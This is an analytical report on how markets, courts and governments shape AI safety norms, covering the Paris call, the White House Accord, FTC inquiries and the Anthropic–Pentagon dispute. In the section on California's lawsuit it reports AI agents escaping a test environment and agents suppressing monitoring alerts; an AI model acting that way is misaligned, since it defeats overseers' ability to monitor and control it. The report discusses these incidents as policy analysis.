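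It also would not stop anyone else from suing. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that subscribers would get less for their money. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own. Their main evidence seems to be the public exchange of 12 September and the July statement. American courts generally require more than similar conduct to prove an agreement, so the case may fail. It could still make company lawyers nervous about the next joint statement.

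A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect developers that share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Bloomberg reported that Congress had added it to an annual defence bill. As described, the bill would lower the legal risk of sharing information, which is already the least risky form of cooperation, but would not change the risk of agreements on the pace of AI development.

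Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, but the warning is fair. Leading developers would profit from a slowdown that kept them in the lead, and an outsider could not easily tell that motive from concern about safety. A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did needs their assurance that they will, but this is the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats with most suspicion.

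Approval in Washington would not settle the question abroad. The European Union's competition chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Who signed the Paris call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Signatories promise to develop a common framework for assessing models, disclose known risks, support independent evaluation and warn one another of serious incidents. The call also says developers should have ways to shut their models down. It does not address the pace of development. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list of signatories, citing the Canadian prime minister's office.

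| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The United States and China; Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders took part in the meeting |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers |
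| Civil-society bodies | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | |

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on the list of signatories.

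Google and SpaceXAI did not sign, although the heads of both AI businesses had endorsed Amodei's call two months earlier. Cohere had attacked the idea of a few companies writing rules under a waiver, but it signed this public text, which governments and smaller developers had also signed. Among upstream suppliers, no chip maker signed, and Microsoft was the only one of the largest American cloud companies that did. The text could therefore do little to coordinate refusals to supply a developer that broke it.

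An earlier pledge had a broader membership. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. That pledge let each company write its own framework, whereas the Paris call is for common standards, so the stricter terms may have put some firms off. Politics had also changed. In September 2026, 20 countries issued a statement at the United Nations calling for stronger oversight of AI, and President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The lists don't show whether the terms or the politics mattered more.

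Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's announcement mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The planned public directory of test results is more promising. If it records results in a standard form, customers and suppliers could see which developers had submitted to testing, giving them something close to the label in Kandori's model. The directory will not help much if developers can leave out tests that went badly.

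### Where refused customers go

How much non-signatories weaken a safety norm depends on what the norm is meant to prevent. Suppose signatories receive 60% of all harmful requests and refuse every one. If 90% of the refused users then succeed with another company's model, the norm prevents only 6% of the harm. Non-signatories weaken a norm against careless testing much less. If signatories run 60% of the risky experiments and better controls halve their accidents, total accidents fall by 30%, even if no other company changes anything. That advantage shrinks if careful developers lose business to careless ones, which then run more of the experiments.

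Open-weight models make the first kind of leakage worse, because a user can download one and remove its safeguards in private. How long a norm delays misuse therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated roughly a year.

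More recent scores show a clear gap between closed and open-weight models, but it is hard to convert into months. On an index of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45. The leading closed models had scored 53 earlier that month, so a single release widened the gap by five points. An open-weight model may also have already caught up at a dangerous skill even if its average over many tasks is lower.

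If the lag is three months, developers that withhold a dangerous capability give everyone else about three months to prepare. That can be valuable in cybersecurity, where software companies could use the time to find and fix weaknesses. The time helps much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and protective equipment take longer to produce.

Some open-weight developers, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, have signed the Paris call. They can test a model before publishing it and warn others about faults. Hugging Face, which also signed, could remove a dangerous model from its site, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

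## What governments do to private norms

Private pressure often worked in older industries because a government backed it. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a polluter's utilities, and American nuclear operators had reason to heed INPO because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. But governments can also undermine private norms, as Brazilian states did when they took tax breaks away from soy traders.

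In 2026, American authorities began to hold AI developers to some of their safety promises and debated licensing private bodies to regulate them. But they also shut one developer out of defence work because it kept a rule of its own.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

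1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

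The accord has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance, according to National Law Review. It also sets no common testing method, Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". One sentence in the text leaves open the possibility that the four steps could later become law.

On 3 December members of the White House's AI task force met the companies and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) reported.

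| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make some breaches easier to notice. For example, anyone can ask Meta in January whether it has hired an auditor. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because they are internal and a company could set them low. An auditor might then confirm that a company meets a weak standard, which is roughly what happened when chemical companies had to certify their management systems. The commitment on board committees is the weakest because a company can say it aimed to hold a meeting even if its committee never meets.

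### When a broken promise is deception

American law can punish companies for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive, broadly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the signatories may have given the FTC a way to punish them for falling short by making their commitments public.

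Suppose a developer announces that an outside auditor has tested all its controls, and a hospital chooses the developer's model partly for that reason. If the auditor examined only one control, the FTC could bring a case without waiting for an accident. It would have to show that the developer made the claim, that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to buyers.

The FTC has enforced privacy promises this way since the 1990s. It accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and a 2012 order imposed specific duties on the company. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order. Penalties in deception cases usually come only after a company violates an order, so a company that breaks a promise for the first time may face little more than an order to keep it.

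Deception law also depends on what a company has chosen to promise, so a developer that never promised an audit deceives nobody by not having one. A developer can also drop a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to pause development. The legal risk therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, because a promise of "robust controls" is much harder to disprove than a promise of a month of testing before every release.

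Cato raises the related problem that the accord does not bind a new developer that never signed it. Courts might treat the four layers as standard industry practice and find a developer negligent for ignoring them, but this could take years.

Deception law helps with one of the main weaknesses of reputation. Customers can reward a careful developer only if they believe what it says about its tests. A penalty for lying makes honest claims more credible, even when the law doesn't require testing.

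### The FTC inquiry and California's lawsuit

An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, as ABC News reported in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Comparing a company's marketing with its internal records is the obvious way to find out whether it misled its customers.

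The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House task force whose members are negotiating the accord's deadlines. This could help him notice when a company falls behind. It also means enforcement may depend on how the administration feels about the company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, without waiting for the federal inquiry. Only one of his two main legal claims depends on what OpenAI promised.

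California's first claim is that OpenAI deceived the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging among other things that it falsely assured ChatGPT's users that it was safe.

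The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. If the court accepts this, a developer could not escape liability by promising less. The claim would also protect third parties, whom reputation protects least. But it may well fail, since American courts have disagreed about similar claims against opioid painkiller makers.

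Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profit it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the deterrence condition for reputation, giving up the profit would remove the gain from a breach whenever the authorities discovered it, even if no customers left.

OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. The second point deserves some weight because the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information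 and a few dozen redacted messages. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, since a developer could not protect itself by staying silent. Several states have passed such laws, which Tam summarises in *United States*, an article on frontier AI rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection. Bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports nationwide, but none has become law.

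California's law turns a private norm directly into a legal duty by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it has written for itself. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $50 million gain from skipping a test in the earlier example. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore makes it harder to break a commitment secretly but does little to stop a developer from openly dropping it.

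Illinois's compliance audits might check whether OpenAI keeps its own commitments, which none of the company's agreements with its four evaluators covers. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, Illinois may repeat the problems of Gujarat's old system.

Private incentives contributed something here. Developers had begun writing safety frameworks before any state required them, so legislators did not have to invent the norm. But the companies signed the accord at the White House while Congress was debating binding rules, so it is weak evidence of what firms would promise if no government could ever regulate them.

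### Private regulators under public licence

A government that cannot keep up with the technology could leave the detailed rules to licensed private regulators. Hadfield's later proposal with Freedman for competing verifiers is a version of this idea. She had developed it with Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Their system works as follows:

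1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and enforces them.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

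Competition gives the regulators a reason to improve their methods. For example, a regulator that learned to detect a dangerous capability with an automated test could charge less than one that sent a team of experts. The regulators might also compete by being lenient, and only the threat of losing their licence prevents this.

That threat works well if accidents are frequent enough to count, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a lenient one have a 4% chance. The careful regulator has an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 66% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about which regulator deserved its licence.

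### Paying regulators to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to test which government payments would keep private regulators vigilant. In the model, developers and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour brings the highest payoff. Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for catching unsafe conduct can fail, because developers adapt to how hard their regulator works.

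In a simplified example with invented numbers, a careful inspection costs the regulator 20 more than a quick one. Developers know which kind to expect, so they behave safely when inspections are careful and break the rules when inspections are quick, since a quick inspection catches them only 20% of the time.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Quick regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
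| 100 for catching a violation | 0 − 20 = −20 | 20% of 100 = 20 |
| 100, unless the government finds that the regulator missed a violation | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

With a bounty, the careful regulator loses money because it has deterred its clients from committing violations and has none left to catch. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the second kind of payment, which they call a vigilant incentive. The quick regulator in the example misses 80% of violations. If the government later discovers half of those, the regulator has a 40% chance of losing its payment, so being careful pays better.

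The second row depends on the government's ability to find violations the regulator missed. If the government found fewer than a quarter of them, the quick regulator would again earn more. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did this work by re-measuring some of the auditors' readings. An AI regulator would need its own experts with access to the developers' models. Licensing private regulators may let the state employ fewer experts, but it would still need some.

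### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would reward developers for meeting safety standards instead of requiring them to. A government commission would license private bodies, independent of the industry, to publish the standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. A private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the licence of a negligent private body.

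The legal protection in Ball's scheme is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents would cost. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer will join if it expects misuse lawsuits to cost $30 million a year, but not if it expects them to cost $5 million. The lower figure may be more realistic, because American law makes it hard to hold a developer liable for negligence while few precautions are well established. If so, the scheme would attract more developers if courts or legislatures first made liability stricter. A reckless developer close to bankruptcy has the least reason to join, because it has little to lose from a lawsuit.

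The protection also covers the type of harm that other private incentives handle worst. Victims of misuse are often third parties, so a developer loses little business when they are harmed. If a fraudster used a certified model, the victims could still sue the fraudster, who may have no money. Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because courts decide technical questions slowly and only after someone has been harmed. This is a good argument for clearer standards but a weaker one for removing the victims' right to compensation, which the government could preserve by requiring certified developers to pay into a fund.

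By 2026 Ball was more worried about regulation by officials with no clear standard. In April, after Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, he argued that leaving AI alone was unlikely to work. But he wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing agency would put too much power in one place, have to judge too wide a range of risks, and be open to political pressure.

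In June Trump signed an executive order that set up nominally voluntary testing before release. Ball argued that this testing had become compulsory approval in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of companies at the government's request. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

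De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to a secret process. She contrasts it with export controls on computer hardware, whose technical thresholds the government has published. An export-control order had also shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Developers can't adopt a standard they have never seen, so secret reviews may stop individual models without teaching anyone how to build a safer one. They also let officials favour or punish a company for other reasons without outsiders easily noticing.

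### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over two uses of Anthropic's model Claude. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop all of its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

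In late February 2026, according to Mondaq, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic did not give way, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act and declare the company essential to national security, or designate it a supply-chain risk. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both indispensable and dangerous.

Anthropic held its position. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although he expected Anthropic to serve the Pentagon for up to six more months. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. It ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

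### How rivals and customers reacted

The Pentagon had other developers to turn to. Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply its models for all lawful uses. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's statement. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published also allowed all lawful purposes, and it defined the limits largely by reference to existing law and policy. Whether OpenAI kept the same norm as Anthropic or a weaker one depends on how the Pentagon reads that language.

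If all the leading developers had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use an inferior model. Once rivals had signed, Anthropic's refusal hurt the company and probably prevented little of the conduct it objected to.

The dispute may also discourage other companies from refusing. In the earlier example of six firms with different thresholds, an extra cost of $10 million at one firm stopped the norm from spreading. Losing government contracts could easily cost a firm more than that.

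Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, and some users said they were leaving ChatGPT in protest. But several federal agencies said they would end their contracts. Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that figure, and the company has an incentive to overstate it.

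The dispute did not ruin Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a share offering. Investors bought the shares despite the designation, but it is unclear how much more they might have paid without it.

The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's shares were trading well below the previous day's close, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His interview doesn't explain the decline well, because the shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on their first day of trading.

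Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because it sells mainly to businesses and consumers. A small developer that depended on defence contracts would have had to abandon its norm or go out of business.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the first designation and the orders of 27 February while the case continued. She wrote that they looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation", or punishment for constitutionally protected speech. In April the agency that runs much of the government's purchasing restored Anthropic's products to its lists.

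On 27 August Lin set aside the first designation. The law behind it covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly enforcing contract terms did not pose that risk. She also called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. This designation rests on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. He also rejected the claim of retaliation. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company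 refused an essential contract term, not because it had argued publicly for AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

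### May a buyer refuse a supplier with rules?

The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army cannot safely rely on a system that might, as the court put it, "fail to engage" when needed. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious or wrong about autonomous weapons. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

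Private norms also raise the question of who should decide. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance these risks. Voters can remove a president, whereas a private company answers to its owners. People who would welcome Anthropic's two restrictions might object to a supplier that refused to support the defence of an ally.

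These arguments easily justify declining to buy Claude. They also give some support to banning it from contractors' defence work, because a weapon that contains Claude would refuse whatever Claude refuses. They don't justify Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from all commercial dealings with military contractors. In March the government's own lawyers told the California court that the first designation left contractors free to use Claude in other work.

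The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) questions how well the facts support even the narrower ban. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The Pentagon also kept using Claude, including to support operations in the Iran war. This continued use makes it harder to believe that only an immediate designation would have been enough, though it doesn't prove that the risk was imaginary, since replacing a system takes time.

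The firm also warns that the court's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, and asks whether a cloud company would count as a risk if it threatened to cut off a government customer for not paying. A cloud company that reserves the right to suspend a customer for misuse would be in a similar position. Microsoft used that right against an Israeli military unit in 2025. If American courts came to see this right as a security risk, companies selling to the Pentagon would have reason to give up their strongest means of enforcing an acceptable-use policy.

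Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but this one may have better odds because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

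Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord with the administration that had excluded it. The accord calls for developers to guard against cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, which the administration also wants to prevent. Anthropic's two restrictions, however, limited what the administration itself could do. Private norms against threats that a government also wants to prevent may benefit from its support, but norms that limit the government's own actions have to last despite its opposition.

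Governments' power over companies complicates the idea that private incentives could replace regulation. Even a government that passed no AI safety laws would still buy models, award contracts and control exports, and it could use these powers against a company whose safety norm it disliked. Protecting such a norm may therefore require more law, such as a rule that lets an agency reject a supplier over its terms but forbids the agency from retaliating against the supplier's other business.
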